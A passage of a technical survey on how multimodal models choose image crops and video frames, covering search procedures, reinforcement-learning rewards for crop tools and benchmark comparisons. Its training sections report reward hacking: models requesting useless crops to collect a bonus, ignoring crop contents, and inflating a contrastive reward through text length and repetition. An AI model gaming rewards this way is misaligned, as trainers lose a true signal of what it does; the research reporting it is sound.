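2. Make a smaller variant, 0.8 times its size, and a larger one, 1.5 times its size.
3. Cut all three rectangles out of the image.
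4. For each crop, ask the model three times whether it contains enough information to answer the question, allowing only yes or no. The crop's score is the share of yes answers.
5. Return the crop with the highest score to the model in place of the one it requested.
6. Let the model answer or request another crop, up to ten turns. Every new request goes through the same steps.

The score is a practical substitute for the product of coverage and resolution. A crop should get "no" if it misses the target or is too coarse to read. With three probes the score can only be 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1, so ties are probably common.

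Models seem to choose a region more accurately when asked about each crop separately. Liu and colleagues divided each of 50 aerial images into nine equal cells and compared ways of picking one. Asking a separate yes-or-no question about each cell led to a cell centered in the right region 52% of the time, compared with 34% when the model received all nine cells together and chose one, and 12% for a random cell.

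Two other versions use more computation to search more widely. One shifts and resizes the seed crop at random for up to six rounds, mostly keeping changes that raise the score. The other gives the model each candidate crop, asks where it would crop next, and scores the candidate by how useful variants of that next crop would be. A view too coarse to answer from can therefore score highest if it leads to a useful one.

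The main comparison used Qwen3-VL-30B and the basic version of FOVEA. In "plain tool use", the model had the same tools, but its crop requests ran unchanged. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Method | MME-RealWorld-Lite | CV-Bench | V\*Bench | HR-Bench 4K | HR-Bench 8K | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 48.2 | 81.2 | 81.2 | 80.0 | 75.9 | 73.3 |
| Plain tool use | 51.1 | 81.3 | 83.8 | 80.8 | 78.3 | 75.1 |
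| RAP | 40.8 | 72.2 | 86.4 | 79.6 | 80.6 | 71.9 |
| FOVEA | 54.6 | 84.8 | 85.3 | 84.5 | 79.2 | 77.7 |

RAP had the best scores on V\*Bench and HR-Bench 8K, where the target is often a single small object in a large scene. It scored 7.4 points lower than answering directly on MME-RealWorld-Lite and 9.0 points lower on CV-Bench, which tests spatial relations and depth. This is likely because the collage discards most of the scene. FOVEA scored higher than plain tool use in every column, though by less than a point on HR-Bench 8K. HR-Bench accounts for two of the five columns, so the mean depends heavily on it.

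The team also tested 150 questions about aerial and satellite images, where targets are sparse and often almost invisible in the overview.

| Method | Accuracy (%) | Input tokens per question | Output tokens per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain tool use | 45.1 | 46,500 | 300 |
| FOVEA, basic | 47.6 | 301,900 | 3,100 |
| FOVEA, random refinement | 51.4 | 359,300 | 4,000 |
| FOVEA, look-ahead | 54.7 | 441,400 | 17,500 |
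| Oracle crop | 68.0 | | |

Basic FOVEA answered about four more questions correctly than plain tool use, a difference that could be chance, and it used more than six times as much input. Look-ahead gained about 14 questions. It still fell 13.3 points short of the oracle crop, and search failures probably account for most of that gap. Even with the oracle crop, the model answered 32% of the questions incorrectly, and those errors are recognition failures.

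### When the right region is never proposed

All the candidates in basic FOVEA lie around the seed crop. Suppose the model requests a region 600 pixels wide and the target is 1,000 pixels beyond its edge. The larger variant is 900 pixels wide, so it reaches only about 150 pixels further on each side and misses the target. The probes can give all three crops a low score, but they cannot produce a crop elsewhere. Look-ahead also starts from variants of the seed, so it mostly helps when the search begins in roughly the right area.

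This limit explains every error in the earlier test by Liu and colleagues in which the model chose among only three crops. In another of their examples, the target was a green rectangle of grass with a white circular pattern, too small to make out in the overview. The model gave that area almost no chance of containing the target and spent its turns on more ambiguous places. In a third, the target was the largest football field, but the model inspected smaller fields one after another and ran out of turns before reaching it.

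A crop that misses the target can still help the model decide where to look next. The team showed Qwen3-VL-30B an irrelevant area of each of the 150 aerial images and asked again which of nine areas held the target. The probability the model gave to the area it had just inspected fell to nearly zero, and the probability it gave to the correct area rose. But ruling out areas one at a time is slow in a very large image, and the model has only ten turns.

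The more direct remedy is to start from several seeds. In the earlier test, 27 candidates from nine seeds removed most of these errors, but other errors replaced them. With three variants per seed and three probes per variant, nine seeds would require 81 probes for each crop request.

The other procedures are vulnerable to this error in different ways. ZoomEye can eventually reach any part of the image, but it chooses its first branches from coarse views and may stop early on a lookalike. RAP scores every tile at full resolution, so it considers even a small target from the start. Its retriever may still rank the tile too low, and similarity to the question would probably not distinguish the largest football field from the others. ViCrop with a single map cannot correct a wrong first choice.

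### When the crop hides its surroundings

A tight crop can make a detail readable but cut off the context needed to interpret it. *ResVision* (Zhan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a counting question about cell D6 of a grid. The crop made the vertical marks clear but removed the row and column headers, so the model could read the marks correctly but assign them to the wrong cell. In a volleyball photograph, a crop of the arms and ball looked like a "set" (a fingertip pass), but the player's whole pose showed a "bump" (a forearm pass).

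The overview usually remains in the conversation, so the model could in principle match the crop to it. The team's measurements on the Qwen3.8 encoder suggest why this is difficult. A patch's encoding depends on the rest of the image, and a crop contains less of it. The position numbers, which mark where each token lies, also restart from the crop's top left corner. The team encoded the same patch within a full image and within a crop one-eighth as wide, for 50 images. The similarity between the two encodings fell from 1 at full width to 0.39 in the narrow crop, or to 0.31 once the position numbers restarted. Unrelated patches scored 0.26. The share of patches that could be matched to their counterparts fell from 100% to 28%. Text between the overview and the crop weakened the match further.

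ResVision returns the whole image again with every enlarged crop, with a box marking where the crop came from. The team compared this with VISTA, which returns only the crop, on 11,221 questions from 29 benchmarks. Returning the whole image raised average accuracy across four models from 2026 from 73.7% to 75.1%, with each model gaining 1.1 to 2.0 points. The gain was larger on five benchmarks chosen for fine visual detail, at 4.2 points for Kimi-K3 and 5.4 for Qwen3.8-Flash-Next.

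The full system also resizes the image before the model's first look, enlarging finely detailed pictures up to a limit of 4,096 tokens. With both changes, the average over the 29 benchmarks reached 76.9%, and the gains over VISTA ranged from 1.5 to 4.8 points. Runs took from 3% less to 10% more time than with VISTA. Resizing alone gained as much as returning the whole view alone. On the five detail benchmarks, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next matched or beat VISTA when it answered in one pass from the whole image enlarged fourfold. So for pictures of ordinary size, some of the benefit of cropping comes from enlargement, which does not require choosing a region.

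ResVision loses detail in very large photographs because it cuts its crops from the resized image, which holds at most about 4.2 million pixels, rather than from the original file. An 8K image has 33 million pixels, so resizing would discard about seven-eighths of them before the first crop. A system for such images should return the whole view but cut the crop from the original.

Showing the model where a region sits in the whole image is not always enough. ZoomEye gives LLaVA-OneVision-7B the whole image with a red rectangle around the region it found. On MME-RealWorld questions about the position of objects in aerial images, ZoomEye lowered the model's accuracy from 61.4% to 48.5%. In the example Shen and colleagues show, the search found the target, but the model failed to relate it to the full scene. ZoomEye shrinks the overview to the encoder's fixed input size, 384 pixels for this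 model, so landmarks may have been too blurred to help.

### Matching the procedure to the image

The size of the target is the most useful guide. *Look Before You Zoom* (Tran, Le and colleagues, 2026) compared RAP, ViCrop and the unaided model on the same questions. Some of these came from GQA, a set of questions about photographs of everyday scenes, and were sorted by the size of the object they were about. The table gives the accuracy of LLaVA-1.5-7B in percent.

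| Questions | Whole image only | ViCrop | RAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| V\*Bench, tiny objects | 36.6 | 55.3 | 69.1 |
| HR-Bench 4K | 35.0 | 48.6 | 50.6 |
| TextVQA, text in photographs | 40.6 | 50.0 | 44.5 |
| GQA, large objects | 74.0 | 74.8 | 71.1 |

For one tiny object in a large photograph, RAP is the best first choice, with ZoomEye as an alternative when running a second model is impractical. For text in an ordinary photograph, ViCrop uses less compute and did better here. For a large object, the whole image is usually enough, and tiles tend to break the object up. Tran and colleagues trained a small program to choose among the three options for each question. It reached 63.2% overall, against 60.9% for either ViCrop or RAP alone. Whether to crop at all depends partly on compute, which a later section covers.

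A collage of tiles works poorly for charts, tables, forms and diagrams, because reading them depends on their headers, axes and legends. It also works poorly for questions about where something is or how two objects relate. In both cases, returning a crop together with a readable view of the whole page or image is safer.

In aerial images, where the overview may not show the target, trying several starting points matters more than carefully adjusting one crop. Look-ahead is worth trying if the answer is important enough to justify using nearly ten times the input tokens. FOVEA also works with models available only as a paid service, provided they can request crops, because its probes need only yes-or-no text answers.

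How much these procedures help depends on the model as well as the image. On V\*Bench, RAP raised LLaVA-1.5-7B's score by 42 points in tests by Wang and colleagues, but it raised Qwen3-VL-30B's by only about 5. ViCrop helped LLaVA-1.5 a lot, but in tests by Tran and colleagues, the newer Qwen3-VL-2B did slightly worse with it than with no cropping. Before adopting any of these procedures for a current model, it makes sense to compare it with the simplest alternative, sending the image at the highest resolution the model accepts.

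## Training a model to choose its own crops

ZoomEye, RAP and FOVEA search while the user waits, and every question requires extra model calls. Training moves most of that computation to an earlier stage. A trained model specifies crops as part of its normal output, and the software only has to cut them out. Most published training methods start from the same open-weight model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

### Imitation and reinforcement

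A rollout is one complete run of a model on one question, including its reasoning, crop requests and answer. In imitation, usually called supervised fine-tuning, developers collect example rollouts, often from a stronger model, and adjust the weights to make the model more likely to produce the same text. The model quickly learns the format of a crop request this way, but it also picks up the good and bad habits in the examples.

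In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own rollouts and a formula scores them. Most of the methods here use an algorithm called GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), which generates several rollouts for each question and compares them with each other:

advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Training makes the text of rollouts with a positive advantage more likely and the text of those with a negative advantage less likely. If 4 of 16 rollouts are correct and get a reward of 1, while the other 12 get 0, the correct ones have an advantage of about +1.7 and the wrong ones about −0.6. If all 16 are right or all 16 are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

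*Learning Where to Look* (2026) gives the typical reward as a weighted sum:

R = w_acc × r_acc + w_fmt × r_fmt + w_tool × r_tool

The three terms score the answer, the format of the output and the use of the crop tool, and the weights set how much each one counts. Some developers add a bonus for cropping, others apply a penalty when a rollout crops too often, and a few leave out the tool term. In most versions, the reward does not depend on whether the crop showed the relevant part of the image.

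The bonus exists because models otherwise tend to stop cropping. *Pixel Reasoner* (Su, Wang and colleagues, 2025) calls this the "learning trap". A model that is new to cropping places its boxes badly, so its rollouts with crops earn less reward than its text-only rollouts. Many training questions also don't need a crop. The model therefore drops the tool before learning to use it well.

### DeepEyes: reinforcement learning alone

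In *DeepEyes*, Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B by reinforcement learning alone, without imitation learning. The reward is the sum of an answer term, a format term and a bonus that the model earns only if its answer is right and the rollout contains at least one crop. Each rollout could contain up to six crops.

Without example rollouts, the choice of questions matters more. The team removed questions that the untrained model always or never answered correctly. For questions about fine detail, they kept only those that the model could answer when given the correct region. Training took 80 steps, each with 256 questions and 16 rollouts per question, or about 330,000 rollouts in all. In the first 20 steps, the model cropped more and more but placed its boxes badly. From then until about step 45, it cropped often and its accuracy rose. After that it cropped less, but its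 boxes still overlapped well with the marked targets.

The team also trained several variants. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Training | V\*Bench | HR-Bench 4K | HR-Bench 8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (Qwen2.5-VL-7B) | 71.2 | 68.8 | 65.3 |
| Reinforcement learning with text reasoning only | 88.5 | 75.4 | 60.8 |
| Cropping allowed, no bonus | 87.4 | 53.4 | 55.4 |
| Bonus for cropping, right or wrong | 87.4 | 72.1 | 71.8 |
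| Bonus for cropping only if the answer is right | 90.1 | 75.1 | 72.6 |

Without the bonus, the model soon stopped cropping. With a bonus for any crop, it cropped a minimal amount throughout training. Cropping increased gradually only with the conditional bonus. The headline score of 90.1% on V\*Bench is weak evidence that cropping helped, because training without any crops reached 88.5%, or about three fewer correct answers out of 191. The 12-point difference on HR-Bench 8K is much stronger evidence, and a later section examines how much, if any, of such gains comes from the crops.

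### Examples first, then rewards

Pixel Reasoner, Mini-o3 and Thyme begin training with imitation. The table compares them with DeepEyes. The counts for Mini-o3 and for DeepEyes's questions come from *LogT* (Fu, You and colleagues, 2026).

| Method | Example rollouts | Reinforcement learning data | Extra reward | Tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | None | 47,000 questions | Bonus for cropping if the answer is right | Crop |
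| Pixel Reasoner | 7,500 | 7,500 questions | Bonus while cropping is rare, penalty for too many operations | Crop, or select video frames |
| Mini-o3 | 7,300 | 9,700 questions | None | Crop |
| Thyme | About 500,000 | Public questions and 10,000 newly annotated images | Bonus for an answer that follows from the reasoning | Code that the model writes |

For Pixel Reasoner, Su and colleagues first had GPT-4o write the example rollouts directly. GPT-4o sometimes requested a bad crop, ignored it and still answered correctly, which would have taught the new model to do the same. The team therefore switched to a template in which GPT-4o described the whole image and then the region known to contain the answer, and software joined the two descriptions with a crop request between them. In some examples, the team inserted a wrong crop before the right one to teach the model to recover from mistakes.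 They excluded the wrong request from training so that the model would not learn to make it.

Their reward is

R = r_acc + α × max(H − h, 0) × c + β × min(N − n, 0)

Here h is the share of the model's rollouts on this question that use a visual operation, such as a crop, and c is 1 if this rollout uses one and 0 if not. The target share H is 0.3, according to *Learning to Zoom Efficiently with a Contrastive Curriculum* (Helm and Gurevych, 2026). If 2 of 16 rollouts contain a crop, h is 0.125 and each of the two earns a bonus of 0.175α. The bonus disappears once 30% of the rollouts contain a crop. The last term subtracts β for every operation beyond N. This design gets the model to practice cropping on every question, but it rewards a useless crop as much as a good one.

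Mini-o3 has the simplest reward and the longest rollouts. After imitation, Lai and colleagues trained it using a reward with no term for tool use and capped rollouts at six tool uses. To encourage long rollouts, they used what *InSight-o3* calls over-turn masking, which leaves rollouts that exceed the turn limit out of the update so that the model does not learn to avoid long searches. Dong and colleagues counted an average of 5.5 tool calls per question in training for Mini-o3, 1.0 for DeepEyes and 0.8 for Pixel Reasoner.

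Turns are a poor measure for *Thyme* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), because one piece of code can crop, enlarge and rotate an image in a single step. The model writes Python code, and a sandbox (an isolated environment for running code safely) executes it and returns the result. The code can also raise the contrast of a faint picture or do arithmetic. One stray character can make the code fail, so during reinforcement learning the team switched off random variation whenever the model was writing code and kept it for the reasoning. Without this change, most of the code failed and the model drifted toward not writing any, another case of the learning trap.

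Their reward has an unusual form:

R = result × (1 + 0.5 × consistency) + 0.5 × format

The consistency term measures whether the answer follows from the reasoning. It multiplies the result, so a wrong answer can score at most 0.5, even if it is consistent with the reasoning.

On MME-RealWorld, Thyme scored 67.1% on perception questions and 48.4% on reasoning questions, compared with 60.9% and 38.6% for the untrained model. The gains were concentrated where the untrained model was weak. The score for reasoning about surveillance images rose from 26.1% to 47.4%, while the score for reading text gained only 1.4 points, from 87.0%. It is hard to tell how much of the improvement comes from code rather than plain cropping. Zhang and colleagues point out that current benchmarks contain mostly clean images, which rarely need rotating or extra contrast.

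### Why a model may learn to ignore its crops

Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Focus and Precise Cropping*, noticed that DeepEyes often stated its answer before cropping. When they replaced its crops with random noise, its accuracy on V\*Bench fell from 85.9% to 85.4%, a difference of one question.

Their explanation is that, during training, methods like DeepEyes show the model the whole image and then cut crops from it at the same resolution, so a crop removes the surroundings but adds no new pixels. In this test, the team set a limit of 16,384 visual tokens, which is about 12.8 million pixels at 28 × 28 pixels per token. The average V\*Bench photograph has about 3.6 million pixels, so the whole photograph reaches the encoder at full size.

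Vohra and Xu found that tiles can help even when the photograph arrives at full size, but the reward doesn't encourage the model to seek that benefit. Under a conditional bonus, a model that can already answer from the overview earns the full reward by requesting any crop. Dong and colleagues saw this behavior when they added such a bonus and described it as reward hacking, which means raising the score without doing what the score was meant to encourage.

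### A blurred overview

Zhao and colleagues' remedy is to make the crop necessary by shrinking the overview while still cutting crops from the original file. A sharp overview makes the crop unnecessary and a very blurred one hides where to look, so they set the amount of shrinking separately for each training question. Software shrinks the image step by step until the untrained model's answer from the smaller copy differs from its answer from the original. That copy becomes the overview for training. The reward is the same as for DeepEyes.

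This created a new problem. With a blurred overview, a larger crop contains more of the missing detail, so the model kept enlarging its boxes. In a second stage, the team took 256 harder questions from Mini-o3's training data and marked the evidence by hand with nested boxes, for example the words on a sign and then the entire sign. A further reward, the "grounding loss" of the paper's subtitle, scores the position of the model's box:

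r_geo = ω × r_IoU + (1 − ω) × r_L1

The first part is the overlap between the model's box and the best-matching marked box, divided by the total area they cover together. It counts only if the model's box covers more than 90% of the smallest marked box, since otherwise a tight box that cuts off the answer would score well. Few boxes pass that test early in training, so the second part gives some credit for corners that are close to the right place.

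The table gives the team's results, in percent, for two sizes of overview. Crops always came from the original image.

| Model | HR-Bench 8K, 1,024 tokens | HR-Bench 4K, 1,024 | V\*Bench, 1,024 | HR-Bench 8K, 16,384 tokens | HR-Bench 4K, 16,384 | V\*Bench, 16,384 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel Reasoner | 59.9 | 65.8 | 73.9 | 66.9 | 73.6 | 84.3 |
| DeepEyes | 62.0 | 63.9 | 75.9 | 69.5 | 72.9 | 85.9 |
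| Mini-o3 | 66.0 | 70.7 | 80.1 | 65.6 | 69.0 | 88.0 |
| Zhao and colleagues | 72.1 | 75.3 | 80.6 | 75.4 | 76.4 | 89.5 |

With 1,024 tokens, their model did better on HR-Bench than DeepEyes did with sixteen times as many. It also took less time per question on HR-Bench 8K, at 2.8 seconds against 12.4 for DeepEyes and 27.8 for Mini-o3. Its accuracy lead over Mini-o3 is less certain because the team turned off random sampling for Mini-o3 and counted any run that reached 12 turns as wrong. Lai and colleagues, who averaged 32 sampled runs per question, reported that Mini-o3 scored 73.3% on HR-Bench 8K and 77.5% on HR-Bench 4K, the latter above the new model's 76.4%.

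Most of the gain came from the blurring. With 1,024 tokens, a model trained in the older way scored 61.0% on HR-Bench 8K. The first stage raised this to 69.9%, and the second to 72.1%. After the first stage, the model also depended more on the content of its crops. Replacing them with human-marked regions or with noise made a difference of 18.5 points, compared with 4.5 points after the older training.

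The new model still scored 8.9 points lower on V\*Bench with the small, blurred overview than with the large one. Its accuracy on questions about the relative position of two objects, almost all of which depend on a view that contains both, fell from 86.8% to 77.6%.

### Rewarding the crop itself

The hand-marked boxes of Zhao and colleagues are one way to tell the model directly that a crop was good. Dong and colleagues use such boxes much more heavily in ToolsRL. For 200 steps, the model only practices locating the objects that a sentence mentions, and it earns no reward for answering questions about them. For the next 200 steps, it earns rewards only for right answers and correct format, with the tools still available.

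The score for a crop in the practice stage is

2TP / (2TP + 0.1 × FP + FN)

TP is the area of the target inside the crop, FP is the rest of the crop, and FN is the rest of the target. A crop that contains the whole target but is ten times its size scores 0.69. A crop that contains exactly half the target and nothing else scores 0.67. So cutting off half the target lowers the score about as much as including extra area nine times the target's size.

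ToolsRL scored 92.5% on V\*Bench, but a model that the team trained on answers and format alone reached about 91%. Training in stages made more difference on harder material. On VisualProbe, ToolsRL scored 46.5%, compared with 41.9% for answer rewards alone and 41.4% for tool and answer rewards at once. On scanned documents that the team had rotated or flipped, the scores were 77.3%, 62.6% and 58.1%, in the same order. When the model had to learn to use the tools and to answer at the same time, it mostly fell back on text reasoning. Mini-o3 scored higher than ToolsRL on VisualProbe, with 55.1%.

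Helm and Gurevych make a similar argument about the order in which a model should learn to crop. In a rollout, the model decides whether to crop before it decides where, but they argue that it makes sense to learn where first. They leave the question of when a crop is worthwhile for later training, and they want to train without marked boxes.

1. The model requests a crop, sees it, and writes some more text ending in an answer. If the answer is right, the software assumes that the crop was good.
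2. The software makes a decoy, a second box near the first one.
3. It feeds the model the decoy crop in place of the real one and computes how probable the model's own text would then have been. Nothing new has to be generated, so this is cheap.
4. The reward is log(2P / (P + P′)), where P is the probability of the text after the real crop and P′ its probability after the decoy.

If the text is equally likely after the real crop and after a decoy, the crop made no difference and the reward is 0. If the text is three times as likely after the real crop, the reward is 0.41, and the maximum is 0.69. In practice, the software computes the reward token by token and limits the total. Training begins with decoys that don't overlap the real box and moves to ones that overlap it more and more. This progression is the "contrastive curriculum". With easy decoys alone, the model learned to raise its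 reward through the length of its text or by repeating phrases from before the crop.

After a second phase with answer rewards only, the model averaged 77.1% over V\*Bench, both HR-Bench sets and MME-RealWorld, compared with 75.9% for Mini-o3 in the same evaluation. The model used one crop per question. Replacing the contrastive reward with Pixel Reasoner's bonus gave 76.2%, and replacing it with DeepEyes's gave 75.9%, so the choice of reward changed the average by only about a point. On the team's own test, which hides one muffin in a grid of chihuahuas, the DeepEyes bonus did better, with 74.4% compared with 67.4% for the contrastive reward. The method worked on a second base model, InternVL3.5-8B, but not well on a third, Gemma 4 E4B. It also requires a model that answers some questions correctly from the start, because a rollout with a wrong answer earns no tool reward.

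*Learning Where to Look* first examines the errors that remain after training. Qwen3-VL-8B answered 23 of the 191 V\*Bench questions wrongly, and in about 17 of those cases it had cropped a region that didn't contain the evidence. After DeepEyes-style training it made 19 errors, about 15 of them with the same cropping mistake. These numbers are small, but they suggest that rewarding correct answers does little to improve where the model crops. One reason is that GRPO gives the whole rollout a single score, so a good crop loses credit if the model then misreads it, and a useless crop gains credit if the model guesses right.

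The paper's method, Observation Policy Optimization (OPO), gives the crop its own score. For each question, the model runs two rollouts, each only as far as its first crop request. The software measures the model's uncertainty as it writes the coordinates. On V\*Bench, this was more than twice its uncertainty on ordinary reasoning text. Where uncertainty was especially high, the software returns to the point just before the request and has the model choose again, discarding boxes that nearly repeat an earlier one. These new choices fill most of the remaining six places in a group of eight rollouts.

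The result is a set of rollouts with the same beginning but different crops. A separate model with fixed weights receives the question, the right answer and each crop, and rates the crop as insufficient (−1), partial (0) or sufficient (1). Suppose four crops get −1, −1, 0 and 1. Subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation, as usual, gives the sufficient crop an advantage of +1.5 and each insufficient crop −0.9. The training applies these advantages only to the tokens of the crop request. All other text gets the ordinary advantage from the final answer. Training can therefore reinforce a good crop even when the final answer is wrong.

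In this table, both methods used the same training data and the same crop tool. Accuracy is in percent.

| Model and training | V\*Bench | HR-Bench 4K | HR-Bench 8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-2B, DeepEyes-style | 82.7 | 71.5 | 71.1 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B, OPO | 85.9 | 78.4 | 76.4 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, DeepEyes-style | 84.8 | 71.5 | 68.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, OPO | 88.5 | 74.0 | 68.1 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, DeepEyes-style | 90.1 | 82.4 | 77.8 |
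| Qwen3-VL-8B, OPO | 92.7 | 85.5 | 80.8 |

OPO was ahead in each of these comparisons, though by only a tenth of a point in one. The 2B model reached 83.8%, 76.5% and 73.8% when it tried alternative crops without the separate credit, so both halves of the method contributed. The same paper lists a competitor, ZwZ-8B, that learned from close-up views during training but answers in one pass without cropping. It scored 82.0% on HR-Bench 8K, more than OPO.

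### Better examples instead of more elaborate rewards

Fu and colleagues, mostly at Meta, think the field has put its effort in the wrong place, and they blame the example rollouts used for imitation. They found that imitation can lower accuracy. Mini-o3 averaged 40.6% over seven test sets after its imitation stage, while Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which had no such stage, averaged 50.2%. When they applied the same reinforcement learning to the imitation-stage models of earlier projects, accuracy soon leveled off, often no higher than if they had started from the original model.

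LogT generates training examples with open-weight models and no human labor. It picks objects that cover less than 1% of a photograph and generates a question about them from the whole image and two close-ups. A second model checks the question and its answer. If Qwen2.5-VL-7B answers correctly without cropping in all eight attempts, the example shows a direct answer. For the other questions, a language model first writes a plan that either moves from a landmark to the target (find the person, then the backpack) or divides the scene and searches it part by part. Another model then writes the reasoning and crop requests according to the plan.

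Imitating 7,100 such rollouts brought Qwen2.5-VL-7B to an average of 59.6%, slightly above the 57.7% of the finished Mini-o3. Training on 5,400 of them took 3.2 hours on eight GPUs and produced nearly the same score. Then 100 steps of reinforcement learning raised the average to 67.3%. The reward was 1 for a right answer, 0.5 for correct format and nothing for cropping. In 94% of the V\*Bench rollouts that required a crop, at least one crop contained 80% or more of the target. The model used fewer than half as many crops as Mini-o3, which averaged 4.3.

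Three of the seven test sets are the three levels of VisualProbe, which tests the kind of search the examples teach. On MME-RealWorld-Lite, which covers many other tasks, LogT scored 53.0% and DeepEyes scored 53.5%. Training by imitation alone had lowered the score from 48.5% to 46.0%.

Zhao and colleagues object to all training by imitation, arguing that a student model can't outperform the teacher that wrote its examples. LogT is a counterexample on at least one benchmark. A 7B model trained on 4,000 rollouts written with Qwen2.5-VL-32B beat that larger model by 4.2 points on V\*Bench. Helm and Gurevych showed that a model can also be trained without any imitation. Good examples still save a lot of computing time, but using poor ones is worse than using none.

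### Comparing the scores

Few studies compare these methods fairly with one another, and different teams report different scores for the same trained model. The table gives V\*Bench accuracy in percent.

| Model | Original report | Zhao and colleagues | Fu and colleagues | Helm and Gurevych |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | 90.1 | 85.9 | 83.3 | |
| Pixel Reasoner | 84 | 84.3 | 81.7 | 84.8 |
| Mini-o3 | 88.2 | 88.0 | 89.5 | 86.9 |

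Published scores for DeepEyes on this benchmark vary by almost 7 points, which is more than the lead most 2026 methods report over each other. One cause, according to Zhao and colleagues, is that they shuffled the order of the answer options and Zheng and colleagues did not. Test setups also differ for Pixel Reasoner, because Fu and colleagues turned off a feature that enlarges the model's boxes before cropping. Comparisons in which one team trained every version itself, as in the OPO table, are much more reliable than a ranking of published scores.

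### What the companies have published

All of these experiments used open-weight models. In its 2025 announcement that o3 and o4-mini could zoom in on images, OpenAI also acknowledged "redundant or unnecessary tool calls and image manipulation steps", as quoted by Fu and colleagues. Zheng and colleagues wrote that year that OpenAI had not disclosed o3's inner mechanism, which is partly why they built DeepEyes. Neither statement covers later models such as GPT-6 Astra.

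The image limits given earlier, which OpenAI, Google and Anthropic publish for their current models, show how much detail a crop can add. GPT-6 Astra's default setting keeps an ordinary phone photograph at full size, so a crop from it contains no new pixels. DeepEyes learned to ignore its crops under this same condition. Anthropic's lower limits would shrink the same photograph, so a crop from the original would restore detail. The limits do not show what reward a company used, whether its models imitated example rollouts, or whether the overview in training was blurrier than the crops.

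## Choosing the segment in a long video

A model that answers questions about a long video has to choose when to look before it can choose where. An hour has 3,600 seconds, so 64 evenly spaced frames lie about 56 seconds apart. If an event lasts d seconds and the gap between frames is g seconds, the chance that at least one frame shows the event is

p = d / g, or 1 if d is at least as long as g

For a five-second event, p is 5 / 56.25, or about 9%. If a question depends on two separate five-second events, the chance that both appear is below 1%. A model would need 720 frames to guarantee one from the event, and 2,160 to guarantee three, which is enough to show something changing. At 250 tokens per frame, those are 180,000 and 540,000 tokens, compared with 16,000 for the original 64 frames. But if the five minutes containing the event are already known, 64 frames spread evenly across them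 are less than five seconds apart, so at least one will show the event.

*FORGE* (Kaviani and AlRegib, 2026) reports that the evidence for a question occupies a median of 2.1% of the video on Video-MME and 1.5% on LongVideoBench, two common test sets. At those shares, only about one of 64 evenly spaced frames would show any of the evidence.

Some models sample far more densely. Google's Gemini 3 Flash (2025) takes one frame per second by default, according to *SAVE* (Wilk, Prokudin and Wang, 2026). A five-second event then appears in about five frames, but longer videos produce more frames to process, and a few videos in the paper's tests exceeded the model's context window.

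### Scoring frames against the question

The simplest selectors keep the frames that a small model such as CLIP rates most similar to the question, as RAP does with image tiles. Used alone, this method tends to return many near-identical frames from one scene, so most selectors also spread the chosen frames across the video.

*MetaSampling* (Dahal and Banerjee, 2026) tested four such selectors on 5,586 questions from Video-MME, LongVideoBench and LVBench (whose videos average over an hour). Each selector could pass at most 64 frames to the answering model. The table gives overall accuracy in percent for three answering models.

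| Selector | How it chooses | Qwen3.5-9B | InternVL3.5-8B | VideoLLaMA3-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AKS | Balances fit to the question against coverage of the video | 64.2 | 61.6 | 50.9 |
| FOCUS | Tries different stretches and samples the promising ones more | 62.4 | 60.6 | 50.7 |
| AdaQ | Draws frames at random, more often where they fit the question | 65.0 | 62.4 | 51.4 |
| VideoITG | Uses a scoring model trained for this task | 68.7 | 65.5 | 54.2 |

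The trained selector scored about 3 to 4 points higher than the next best selector with every answering model. The answering model mattered more, since replacing VideoLLaMA3 with Qwen3.5 added 12 to 14 points with the same selector.

Dahal and Banerjee's method runs a selector twice. It first picks 12 frames from the whole video, then divides the video into six equal parts and gives more of the remaining frames to the parts where those 12 fell. The method reduced the number of frames by an average of 8.9% across 36 combinations of selector, answering model and test set, with a reduction in every combination, and raised accuracy in 25 of them. With AKS and InternVL3.5 on LVBench, accuracy rose by 3.4 points even though the model received 52 frames instead of 64. When the one-pass and two-pass versions used about the same number of frames, the two-pass version was only 0.3 points more accurate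 on average.

### Searching from coarse to fine

Scoring a fixed set of frames can't find an event that none of them shows. A coarse-to-fine search samples again where the first results look promising. Suppose the software takes 60 frames from an hour, one per minute, then 60 from the best five minutes, and finally 60 from the best half minute, half a second apart. The search uses 180 frames in total, while sampling the whole hour that densely would take 7,200.

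T\*, which Ye, Wang and colleagues proposed in *Re-thinking Temporal Search for Long-Form Video Understanding* (2025), works on this principle and zooms in step by step on relevant stretches. The accompanying test set, LV-Haystack, requires finding a few relevant frames among tens of thousands, so it tests the search separately from the final answer. Wilk and colleagues group T\* with methods that follow a fixed procedure and leave most of the selection to small auxiliary models. The large model then processes the chosen frames only once, which takes little compute, but the small models limit how good the search can be.

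A coarse-to-fine search also needs a clue at the coarse stage. A five-second event is probably absent from the first 60 frames sampled, so the search relies on the surrounding scene lasting long enough to appear in them. If someone drops a cup during a ten-minute kitchen scene, frames of the kitchen lead to the right place. If the event is a brief cutaway to somewhere else, the sampled frames give no clue to its location. This is the video form of the information cliff that Liu and colleagues described for images.

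In an agent, the large model makes these decisions itself. *Active Video Perception* (2025) has the model plan what to look for, watch a stretch of the video, and check whether it has enough evidence. If it doesn't, it plans again. The released version uses Gemini's video interface to set the frame rate and resolution for each stretch. *Deep Video Discovery* (2025) first builds a searchable database of the whole video, with written descriptions of short clips. The agent then has separate tools for browsing the whole database, searching for clips, and inspecting frames from the video itself.

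### Models trained to request frames

In *VideoBrain*, Zou, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained the open-weight model Qwen3-VL-8B to search a video for the frames it needs. The model starts with 16 evenly spaced frames and can request more for up to five rounds. One tool takes a short description and returns the four frames that match it best. The other returns eight evenly spaced frames from an interval the model chooses. A reward during training discouraged requests on questions the model could answer from the first 16 frames.

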